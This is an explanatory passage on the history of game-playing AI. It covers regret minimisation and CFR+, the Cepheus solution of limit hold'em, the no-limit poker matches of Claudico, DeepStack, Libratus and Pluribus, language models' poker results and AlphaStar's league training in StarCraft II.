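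In round 3 Anna's regrets are in a ratio of three to one, so she shows heads 75% of the time. Ben still always shows heads. On average he now loses 0.25 a round, while he would win 0.5 with tails, so his regret for tails rises slightly to −6.

The players keep reacting to each other, and under ordinary CFR their current strategies may not settle down, but their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. Suppose Anna has earned *u* a round on average, and each player's regret per round is at most a small amount *e*. Anna could not have earned more than *u* + *e* with any fixed choice, so nobody can earn more than that against Ben's average strategy. Ben has earned −*u* and could not have earned more than −*u* + *e*, so Anna's average strategy earns at least *u* − *e* against anybody. The value of the game must lie between *u* − *e* and *u* + *e*, so each average strategy is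 within 2*e* of perfect.

Regret matching guarantees that *e* shrinks. If a player has *A* actions whose values never differ by more than *L*, regret per round after *T* rounds is at most *L*√(*A*/*T*), whatever the opponent does. Playing four times as many rounds halves this bound.

Poker has far too many complete strategies to keep a regret for each one. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has only 288 decision points but more than 10<sup>86</sup> complete strategies. CFR instead keeps separate regrets at each information set, a group of game states that look the same to the player whose turn it is. A player who has just received two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands and must act the same way against all of them.

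CFR updates these regrets using the value of each action. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts in one chip and may bet one more. A player with the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Suppose the opponent would fold the jack to a bet and call with the king. The player has the queen in two of the six equally likely deals. Betting wins one chip against the jack and loses two against the king, so its value is 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = −1/6.

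This is a counterfactual value. It accounts for how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead to a situation, but assumes the player does everything possible to get there. If a player passes with the queen and then faces a bet, CFR evaluates a call as if the player always passed with the queen. Without this assumption, CFR would learn little about situations its current strategy avoids, even if avoiding them was a mistake.

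In each iteration, CFR calculates these values throughout the game, updates the regrets and uses regret matching to set new probabilities at every information set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the regrets at the individual information sets, so reducing the regret at each one is enough to move the average strategies towards equilibrium.

### Why CFR+ is faster

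Tammelin invented CFR+ and described it in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), which reports that it converged more than ten times as fast as CFR. Most importantly, CFR+ resets any negative regret to zero. It also updates the two players in turn instead of simultaneously, and it goes through the whole game in every iteration, whereas many CFR programs sample only parts of it. It gives later strategies more weight in the average, so the hundredth counts a hundred times as much as the first.

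The coin game shows why resetting regrets helps. Ben would do better with tails from round 3 on, but his regret for tails has fallen to −6.75, and under ordinary regret matching he doesn't try it until round 7. If both players reset negative regrets to zero after every round, Ben shows tails 62% of the time in round 4. Tammelin and colleagues found that CFR needed 3,539 iterations to reduce exploitability in this game to 0.001, while CFR+ needed 343. In their random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR+ reduced exploitability to 0.0001 in 331 iterations, and CFR had not reached that level after 10,000.

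They proved that CFR+ is at least as good as CFR in the worst case, but not that it is generally faster. Johanson says the team had only an intuition for its speed. The proof also had a gap, because the usual link between regret and equilibrium assumes that both players update simultaneously, while CFR+ alternates their updates. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm constructed an example with alternating updates in which neither player has any regret, yet the average strategies remain exploitable. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, repaired the proof by showing that an update never makes a player's strategy worse against the opponent's current one. The gap did not affect the poker result, because the team had measured the final strategy's exploitability directly.

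*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) found that CFR+ does relatively poorly in games where some actions are very bad mistakes, and presented a variant that outperformed it in every game tested.

### The Cepheus computation

Two-player limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets. Many of them differ only in which suit is which, and merging these leaves 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup>. That was still about a thousand times as many as in any imperfect-information game solved before.

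The regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, so the team had to compress them. They rounded the numbers to integers and sorted similar hands together. The program could then predict each number from earlier ones and store only the error. This reduced the total to 10.9 terabytes, which the team spread across the hard disks of 200 computers with 24 processors each.

To divide the work among 200 computers, the team split the game after the second round of betting. The betting can go 63 ways up to that point, and there are 1,755 essentially different sets of shared cards, which makes 110,565 pieces. One computer handled the start of the game and the other 199 handled the pieces. Each iteration took about an hour, and the team ran 1,579 of them on the 4,800 processors in 68.5 days. A single processor would have needed 900 years. In the University of Alberta's announcement, Bowling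 said Cepheus had played the equivalent of more than a billion billion hands against itself, starting with only the rules.

Cepheus finished with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind a hand, just below the threshold. The team used the latest strategy instead of the average, which turned out to be more exploitable. The calculation also proved that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed. With perfect play on both sides, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind a hand.

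As dealer, Cepheus almost never opens by calling instead of raising, which matches conventional wisdom on a point players had argued about. Unlike strong human players, it hardly ever makes the last permitted raise in the first round of betting as dealer, even with two aces, and as non-dealer it plays more hands than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies may differ, so these habits are not necessarily the only correct ones.

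### Cepheus against programs and people

The 2017 paper reports matches between Cepheus and earlier programs from Alberta. The last two columns of the table give losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Year | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | Not measured | 74.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
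| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

A match is a poor way to measure how close a program is to perfect play. The 2009 Hyperborean was the most exploitable program the team measured, yet it lost less to Cepheus than either version of Polaris did. Because of luck, the margin of error even after 100,000 ordinary hands would be 31 thousandths, more than Cepheus's lead over any program except PsOpti4. To get usable figures, the team played two million hands in duplicate against most of the other programs.

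Over two years, visitors to a public website played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus under 39,564 names, and Cepheus won an average of 0.17 big blinds per hand. Most visitors quit before finishing a single 100-hand match, so this average is weak evidence of how Cepheus would do against good players.

To find better opponents, Bowling and colleagues selected the 821 names with at least 500 hands. They used half of each player's hands to rank the players and the other half to measure their results, so that a lucky player would not be mistaken for a strong one. Cepheus won 225 thousandths a hand from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest. Professionals commonly hope to win 50 from a weaker opponent. The players were volunteers on a website, so the experiment does not show how much Cepheus would win from a leading professional.

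### Objections to the result

A strategy that cannot lose on average may still win less than another strategy would. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium strategy can win money, because many mistakes lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. Even so, Cepheus won only 19 thousandths of a big blind a hand from the 2009 Hyperborean, while the best possible counter-strategy would have won 441.

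Neil Burch, one of Cepheus's creators, accepted this point in Motherboard's *This robot is the best limit texas holdem player in the world*. He said that a professional might win more than Cepheus from a bad player like himself, because professionals try to take advantage of mistakes. The 2017 paper showed that Cepheus still won comfortably from every group of human players, which partly answers the objection, but it did not compare these winnings with what a professional would have won from the same people.

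A more technical objection is that "essentially solved" is not the same as solved. A perfect opponent with an average advantage of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead after a lifetime of play, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would finish ahead about 94% of the time. Cepheus meets the definition of "essentially solved" because 94% is just below the 95% confidence that statisticians usually require. Two perfect opponents who pooled their results could expect to exceed 95%.

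"We're not quite perfect," Bowling told the Press Herald. He and his colleagues explained in the 2015 paper that researchers normally have to approximate the solutions of such games. The remaining error makes no practical difference against a human player, since nobody could memorise Cepheus's strategy and work out the best reply to every part of it.

When *Search in Imperfect Information Games* appeared in 2021, limit hold'em was still the largest imperfect-information game played by humans that anyone had solved. In no-limit poker, researchers aimed to beat professionals rather than solve the game. DeepStack, one of the programs that did so, used a blend of CFR and CFR+.

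## Beating professionals by a measurable margin: no-limit poker, 2017 to 2019

Two-player no-limit hold'em has the same cards and betting rounds as the limit game that Cepheus solved, but players choose the size of their bets. In the version researchers use, the big blind is 100 chips and both players start each hand with 20,000. The first player to act has nearly 20,000 options, compared with three in limit. These choices multiply over four rounds of betting, so the no-limit game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, while limit has about 10<sup>14</sup>. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) compares the no-limit figure with about 10<sup>170</sup> for Go. Cepheus went through the whole limit game 1,579 times, but *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, Carnegie Mellon) points out that no program could go through the no-limit game even once.

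For the same reason, nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable a no-limit strategy is. Researchers can only build an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives a lower bound, so a program that one attacker fails to beat may still lose to a better one. One such attacker, local best response, is given how often the strategy takes each action. It calculates which hands its opponent may hold and picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. Against three leading programs from 2014 and 2016, it won between 3.302 and 4.675 big blinds a hand, at least four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

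Researchers therefore went back to matches against good human players and aimed for a statistically significant win, one by a margin that luck would rarely produce between equally skilled players.

### How luck hides skill

A no-limit player can win or lose 200 big blinds in one hand, so results vary far more than in limit poker, where the standard deviation is about 5 big blinds a hand. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), a new program played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, which won the last annual contest for poker programs in 2018. The new program won 13.5 thousandths of a big blind a hand, with a margin of error of 36.7. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation of a single hand is

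36.7 / 1.96 × √900,000 ≈ 17,800 thousandths

or about 18 big blinds. Even 900,000 hands did not show which program was better.

Suppose a program really has an advantage of 50 thousandths of a big blind a hand, the margin professionals hope for. After *N* hands its average result has a standard error of 18/√*N* big blinds, and by the usual 5% test the result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The expected result reaches that line when

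*N* = (1.96 × 18 / 0.05)² ≈ 498,000

Even then, the program has only a 50% chance of a statistically significant win, because its actual result is as likely to fall below the expected one as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about a million hands. Four professionals playing a combined 6,000 hands a day would need nearly three months to give the program a 50% chance and more than five months to give it an 80% chance.

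### Taking out the luck

Duplicate deals, as in the Polaris matches, cancel only some of the luck. If one human folds early and the partner plays on, the later cards count at only one of the two tables. Duplicate deals also do not help when a rare bluff happens to run into a strong hand.

A statistical method called AIVAT goes further by comparing the result of each chance event with the average outcome and removing the difference from the score. Suppose both players have put in 100 chips, one shared card is still to come, and the program will win with 80% of the possible cards. On average it will win 60 chips. If a good card comes, the program wins 100 and AIVAT subtracts 40. If a bad card comes, the program loses 100 and AIVAT adds 160. Either way the score is 60. The corrections average zero, since 0.8 × 40 = 0.2 × 160, so they favour neither side.

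Nobody knows the exact averages in the middle of a hand, so AIVAT uses estimates. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but the corrections still average zero. AIVAT can correct for the program's random choices in the same way because researchers know the probabilities behind them, which they don't for a human player.

AIVAT also replaces the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it might have played that way, as Johanson's analysis of the Polaris matches did. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that this is possible because the human would have acted the same way whatever the program held.

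*AIVAT* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands. Moravčík and colleagues used the value estimates of their own program, DeepStack, and cut the standard deviation by 85%. The table applies these reductions to a standard deviation of 18 big blinds and shows how many hands it takes for the expected result to reach the 5% line.

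| True advantage (thousandths of a big blind a hand) | Raw results | AIVAT, standard deviation cut to a third | AIVAT, standard deviation cut by 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 498,000 | 55,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 124,000 | 14,000 | 2,800 |
| 150 | 55,000 | 6,100 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 550 | 110 |

### Claudico, 2015

The first match between people and a no-limit program took place at a casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Tuomas Sandholm organised the match and had built the program, Claudico, with Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried. Claudico played Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, four of the best specialists in the two-player game (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*). Each of the four played 20,000 hands, with Polk and Les as one duplicate pair and Kim and Li as the other.

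Like Polaris, the no-limit programs of the time used the solution to a smaller game, called an abstraction, to play the real one. Their programmers reduced 10<sup>160</sup> situations to about 10<sup>14</sup> by allowing only a few bet sizes as well as sorting hands into buckets. When an opponent bet an amount missing from the smaller game, the program rounded it to a nearby amount that was included. Treating a $101 bet as $100 makes little difference, but the best reply to $150 may be very different from the best reply to either $100 or $200. People can look for bet sizes that a program rounds badly.

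Claudico lost by 91 thousandths of a big blind a hand, or about 7,300 big blinds over the match. The professionals were probably better, but the match did not prove it, though a poker news site called the margin of victory huge. With a standard deviation of 18 big blinds a hand, a result over 80,000 hands must reach about 125 thousandths to be statistically significant. Duplicate deals lower that threshold somewhat, but Moravčík and colleagues still cite the match as evidence that 80,000 hands may be too few.

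### DeepStack, 2016

Chess programs look a few moves ahead and evaluate the resulting positions. This method fails in poker because the value of a position depends on the strategy that led to it, so an evaluation function cannot give it one fixed number. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and looks one move ahead. If the opponent picks each sign a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero, so the first player may as well always choose rock. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every time.

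DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, got around this problem by solving only the part of the game just ahead each time it had to act. It then chose an action and discarded the solution, so it never stored a strategy for the whole game. Moravčík and colleagues call this method continual re-solving.

DeepStack keeps two lists during a hand. The first, its range, gives the probability that it holds each possible pair of cards, based on its play so far. Suppose it is equally likely to start with a strong or a weak hand, and it bets with all its strong hands but only a third of its weak ones. After it bets, the probability that its hand is strong is 75%. The second list limits how much the opponent can expect to win from this point with each hand they might hold. Any new strategy DeepStack computes must respect these limits. Without them, it might find a strategy that looked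 good for the rest of the hand but let the opponent profit from having played to reach this point.

After each of its own actions, DeepStack updates both lists from the solution it has just found. When a new shared card appears, it updates the opponent's limits and removes from its own range any hands the card makes impossible. It changes neither list when the opponent acts, so it never has to round an unfamiliar bet.

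Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round. A neural network then uses the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges to estimate what each possible hand is worth to each player. The team solved 10 million random situations with four shared cards and trained one network on them. They used that network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards and trained a second network on those, using no human games for either network.

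DeepStack's exploitability is below *k*<sub>1</sub>*ε* + *k*<sub>2</sub>/√*T* if its networks' error is at most *ε* and each re-solve runs CFR for *T* iterations. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> depend on the game. This guarantee holds only if DeepStack considers every legal bet. To act within five seconds on one graphics card, it considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, so the guarantee did not apply. Local best response still found no weakness and lost to DeepStack by more than 0.35 big blinds a hand.

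Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, DeepStack played online against 33 professionals from 17 countries, recruited with help from the International Federation of Poker. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. After AIVAT was used to reduce the effect of luck, the figure was 486, more than 20 standard errors from zero. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won 394 thousandths per hand. It beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, while its margin of 70 over the eleventh could have been luck.

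### Libratus, January 2017

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Libratus, kept abstraction but relied on it only for the early part of a hand. It first calculated a strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified version of the whole game. This version distinguished all hands in the first two betting rounds, but in the last round it grouped 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million buckets. Libratus computed the blueprint by self-play, using a form of CFR that samples parts of the game and usually skips actions with very poor results. Skipping these actions made the computation three times as fast.

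From the third betting round on, or earlier if no more raises were possible, Libratus solved the rest of the hand in real time, without buckets. Earlier programs had done this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far, which an opponent could exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method, solving a modified game in which the opponent first receives a random hand and then chooses between playing on and taking a fixed payment equal to that hand's value under the blueprint. Libratus had to find a strategy that made playing on unattractive with every hand, so the new strategy would be at least roughly as good as the blueprint.

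Brown and Sandholm tested both methods on poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In one game, the older method cut exploitability from 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 5.5, but in another it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. The safe method reduced it to 23 in the first game and 10 in the second.

Libratus handled unexpected bets in the later rounds similarly. If an opponent bet $150 and the simplified game had only $100 and $200, Libratus solved a new game that included the $150 bet. It chose its reply so that the opponent would gain nothing from the unusual size. In a small test game, this method reduced exploitability to 119 thousandths, compared with 1,465 when bets were rounded.

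Libratus still rounded bets in the first two rounds. Each night of the match, it picked three first-round bet sizes that the humans had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It calculated replies to them and added those that were ready by morning to the blueprint. Libratus used the humans' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, not to learn their weaknesses, and most of the repairs would work against any opponent.

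Real-time solving greatly improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 contest for poker programs. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind a hand, with a margin of error of 15. With real-time solving, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. Libratus used a lot of computing, over 15 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour) according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026).

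The match against people lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Libratus played Kim and Les, who had faced Claudico, along with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, so luck alone would produce a margin this large in about two of every 10,000 such matches. This implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths. The calculation treats hands as independent, which is not strictly true because both sides adapted during the match, but the win was large enough that a modest correction would not change the conclusion.

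### Pluribus, 2019

Most people play poker at tables with more than two players, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm explain why with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each choose a spot on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes a spot in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced, and some may do badly even though they all followed equilibrium strategies. There is also no known efficient way to find an equilibrium in such games.

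Brown and Sandholm gave up equilibrium as the goal for their six-player program, Pluribus, and aimed instead to beat elite professionals consistently. In two-player poker, theory gives some reason to expect that a program that beats a few experts will do well against others too, but no such theory exists for six players, so the only evidence that Pluribus is superhuman is its results.

Pluribus also computed a blueprint by self-play. Early in its learning it used a version of CFR that gives each round more weight than the one before, so the first, random rounds quickly lost influence. During a match it followed the blueprint in the first betting round and searched for a better strategy in later ones. With six players, solving to the end of the hand as Libratus did would take too long, and DeepStack's method would need a great deal of computation, so Pluribus searched only part of the way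 ahead. At the end of its search it assumed that each player could continue with any of four strategies: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. If Pluribus's strategy was one-sided, like always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent in the search could switch to a strategy that exploited it. Pluribus also computed how it would play every hand it might hold before acting with its actual cards, so that its bets would not give them away.

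Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm estimate this would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took about 20 seconds a hand, roughly half as long as professionals take.

In Brown and Sandholm's main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After adjustment with AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind a hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events. The copies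 won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind a hand from them, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and did not adapt to them.

| Program and year | Opponents | Hands | Program's result (thousandths of a big blind a hand) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 specialists | 80,000 | −91 | Over 91 |
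| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 | Under 49 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | +147 | About 80 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | +48 | 49 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 1 professional and 5 copies | 10,000 | +32 | 29 |

The main Pluribus result just misses the usual 5% significance threshold on a two-tailed test. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028, but from a one-tailed test, which counts only luck in the program's favour. The stricter two-tailed test, which Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack, doubles it to 0.056. The second experiment would still pass, and the two together are better evidence than either alone, but Pluribus's lead over human professionals is much less certain than Libratus's.

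Brown considered poker finished as a challenge, calling six-player poker "the final milestone" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Yet nobody has solved even the two-player no-limit game, the goal Schaeffer named in 2015. In November 2026, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues still listed it as unsolved in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*.

### Objections to the matches

DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals, but Brown and Sandholm object that its opponents did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker. Players only had to describe themselves as professionals when they registered. Only the top three won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so anyone who fell far behind had little reason to play carefully or to finish. The published averages imply that the 22 who dropped out lost about 740 thousandths of a big blind a hand, almost exactly what they would have lost by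 folding every time. The 11 who finished are a fairer test, and DeepStack's wins against ten of them show that it had reached professional level, though not that it was superhuman.

The specialists who played Libratus stood to earn more than Pluribus's opponents. Each of the four was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them. A player could earn a large share without beating Libratus, but every additional chip still helped. Pluribus's opponents in the main experiment split $50,000, or between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. That is little money for people who have won millions, but Brown and Sandholm note that AIVAT and secret scores gave the players no reason to gamble on a lucky finish.

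People might also beat a program if they had time to study it. Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Libratus's opponents received a log at the end of each day showing every hand it had held. He estimates that they would have seen only about a third of those hands in normal play. But Libratus repaired its strategy each night, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next. Pluribus did not change during its match, and each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could track how every player behaved. However, they had only 12 days, and 10,000 hands is not many in which to find a rare mistake.

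Nobody has had longer to study either program, because Brown and Sandholm did not release the code. They judged it too risky, since people play poker for money. This matters less for Libratus, because its equilibrium approach gives some protection against opponents who study it. There is no such reassurance for Pluribus, and professionals with months to practise against it might have found a way to win.

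### Language models at poker

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus were built for poker. Large language models, which learn mainly from text, play it much less well, even though that text includes a great deal about poker. The best study is *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), by Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, who work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training. They used the company's own program as the opponent, which had beaten Slumbot by 0.194 big blinds a hand over 150,000 hands. Each language model played it for 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit without any tools, and the researchers used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results.

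Every model lost. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 30. GPT-5.4 lost 178 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204, but these differences are small enough to be due to luck. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362, about twice as much as a player who always folds.

Some mistakes came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong around 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as suited. The models also played too predictably. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it reraised only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent would know to fold. GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents and did not exploit these habits, so a strong human might win more from these models than the program did.

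Expert advice helps language models play poker considerably better. Li and colleagues gave models advice written by experienced players, and a separate program picked out the parts that applied to each decision. GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard's program fell from 132 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 57, well below Slumbot's 194. The players who wrote the advice deserve part of the credit, but the model needed no poker training and no program to solve hands for it.

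Other studies give weaker evidence of how well the models play. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot, and GPT-5-mini won an average of 2.4 big blinds a hand. With a standard deviation of 18, the margin of error after 100 hands is about 3.5 big blinds, so the result does not show that GPT-5-mini was better than Slumbot. Plomecka and colleagues ran a far larger test, with 28 models and 29,932 matches of 100 hands each. But the models played only each other, so the results can rank them but don't show how any of them would do against a professional.

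## Reaching the top league at human speed: StarCraft II, 2019

A StarCraft II player who acts faster gets more moves, unlike a chess or poker player who thinks faster. Someone with a smaller army can win a battle by giving each unit its own orders at the right moment, and simple programs could do this for dozens of units at once long before any program could play the whole game well. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the most successful earlier programs gave tens of thousands of commands a minute or looked at the whole map at once, and still lost to good amateurs. Blizzard designed the game for human hands and eyes, so removing those limits makes it a different game. But people haven't agreed on what makes a real-time match between a person and a computer fair.

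A program could succeed at StarCraft II in at least three ways. It could beat a professional in a match, rank among the best players on the public ladder (the online system that pairs players of similar strength and rates them by their results), or meet the standard in the 2016 survey of AI researchers by beating the best players using only the screen image. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, beat two professionals in December 2018 with advantages that no human has. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, under much tighter limits. In all these games it received lists of units instead of the screen image.

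### Learning from human games

AlphaStar is a neural network with 139 million adjustable numbers. It receives a small overview map and a list of the units it can see, with properties such as their position and health. It then chooses an action, which units should carry it out and where, and how long to wait before looking again. This makes about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step. (The 2017 count of 10<sup>8</sup> was for a different interface.) The network also has a memory, which it needs because enemy units it has scouted may have moved out of sight.

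Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network to imitate people by having it predict each action in 971,000 recorded games from players in the top 22% of the ladder. In most cases the network also received a summary of the player's strategy, which listed the first 20 units and buildings in order and everything that appeared later. The summary helped it learn many styles of play and follow a particular one on request.

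The team then trained AlphaStar further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This raised its win rate against the game's "elite" built-in opponent from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss, one of the three races. The elite opponent is only about as good as a human in Gold, the third-lowest of the ladder's seven leagues. Imitation alone still placed AlphaStar above 84% of the ladder's human players.

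Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game takes thousands of actions, so a program that experiments at random will hardly ever find a good new plan. Suppose it has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose, and reinforcement learning will push it back to ground units before it learns what aircraft can do.

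The team therefore trained AlphaStar to stay close to human play. In some games it earned an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, and it was penalized whenever its choices differed from those of the imitation network. Another part of the network estimated who was ahead during the game, which helped AlphaStar learn which decisions had led to a win. This part, which AlphaStar needed only in training, could see both players' information.

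### Why self-play needed a league

AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In StarCraft II, a program trained this way can keep defeating its latest version without getting any better. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A program that mostly plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then learns to beat paper with scissors, and then goes back to rock. StarCraft II's designers balanced its units in a similar way, so that each type does well against some others and badly against the rest.

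One known remedy is fictitious self-play, in which a program practises against all its earlier versions equally often. In a two-player game like this one, the mixture of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium. But the program wastes many games on opponents it already beats every time.

AlphaStar instead practised more against opponents that gave it trouble. If it had a probability *x* of beating an opponent, it gave that opponent a weight of

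(1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>

where a larger *p* favours difficult opponents more strongly. Suppose *p* is 2, and AlphaStar beats three opponents 100%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.81, so it plays 76% of its games against the opponent it finds hardest, 24% against its equal and none against the one it always beats.

The team applied this rule in a "league" of 12 programs that learned at the same time, together with frozen copies of their earlier versions. The league had three kinds of member:

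- **Main agents**, one for each race, had to beat everybody. They played half their games against past members of the league, chosen by the weighting rule, and at least 35% against the current main agents. The remaining 15% went to opponents they had forgotten how to beat and to past exploiters, or to more self-play if there were none.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it left a frozen copy in the league and started again from the imitation network.
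- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

An exploiter could use an unsound strategy as long as it punished a flaw, so that the main agents would learn to fix it. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by attacking their weak points rather than trying to become good all-round players themselves. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch showed a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, gave the exploiters much of the credit, because one would probably have sneaked through any gap.

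The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Each of the 12 learning programs used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and played 16,000 games at once. After training, a main agent could play on a single graphics card.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's components by training versions without some of them. They used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and a shorter training run to save computing power. They rated the versions on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0, the very easy built-in opponent scores 418 and the elite one scores 603. In the table, each row from the fourth onwards adds something to the row above it.

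| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| Adding a penalty for departing from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| Adding rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| Adding main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Adding league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human games, AlphaStar did much worse than the very easy built-in opponent. A longer run might have gone further, but these results don't suggest that AlphaGo Zero's method, which started from random play, would have worked for StarCraft II. Starting from human play and then letting the program learn freely added only 84 points to what imitation alone achieved. Most of the improvement came from keeping the program close to human strategies while it practised.

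The results for self-play are less clear-cut than the rock-paper-scissors story suggests. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of the mixture that AlphaStar used, while fictitious self-play reached only 1,143. But plain self-play tended to forget how to beat its earlier versions. On average over the run, it won only 46% of its games against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble, compared with 71% for the mixture. So plain self-play produced a strong program, but one with weaknesses that an opponent might find.

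AlphaStar won 82% of its games against a fixed set of opponents when the part of its network that estimated who was ahead could see both sides during training, but only 22% when that part could see one side. Improvements to the network's design raised the imitation stage's win rate against the elite built-in opponent from 0% to 87%. The largest single improvement, from 36% to 71%, came from a transformer, a design that relates every item in a list to every other and is also the basis of large language models.

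### Two 5–0 wins and a defeat

An early version of AlphaStar first played professionals in private. Korzekwa dates its match with TLO to 12 December 2018 and its match with Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz to 19 December. AlphaStar won both 5–0, and DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019.

TLO was a Zerg professional but had to play Protoss, so his defeat is weaker evidence than a loss with his own race would have been. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, places him among the ten strongest Protoss players. His defeat meets the standard of beating a professional, but only for Protoss against Protoss on one map.

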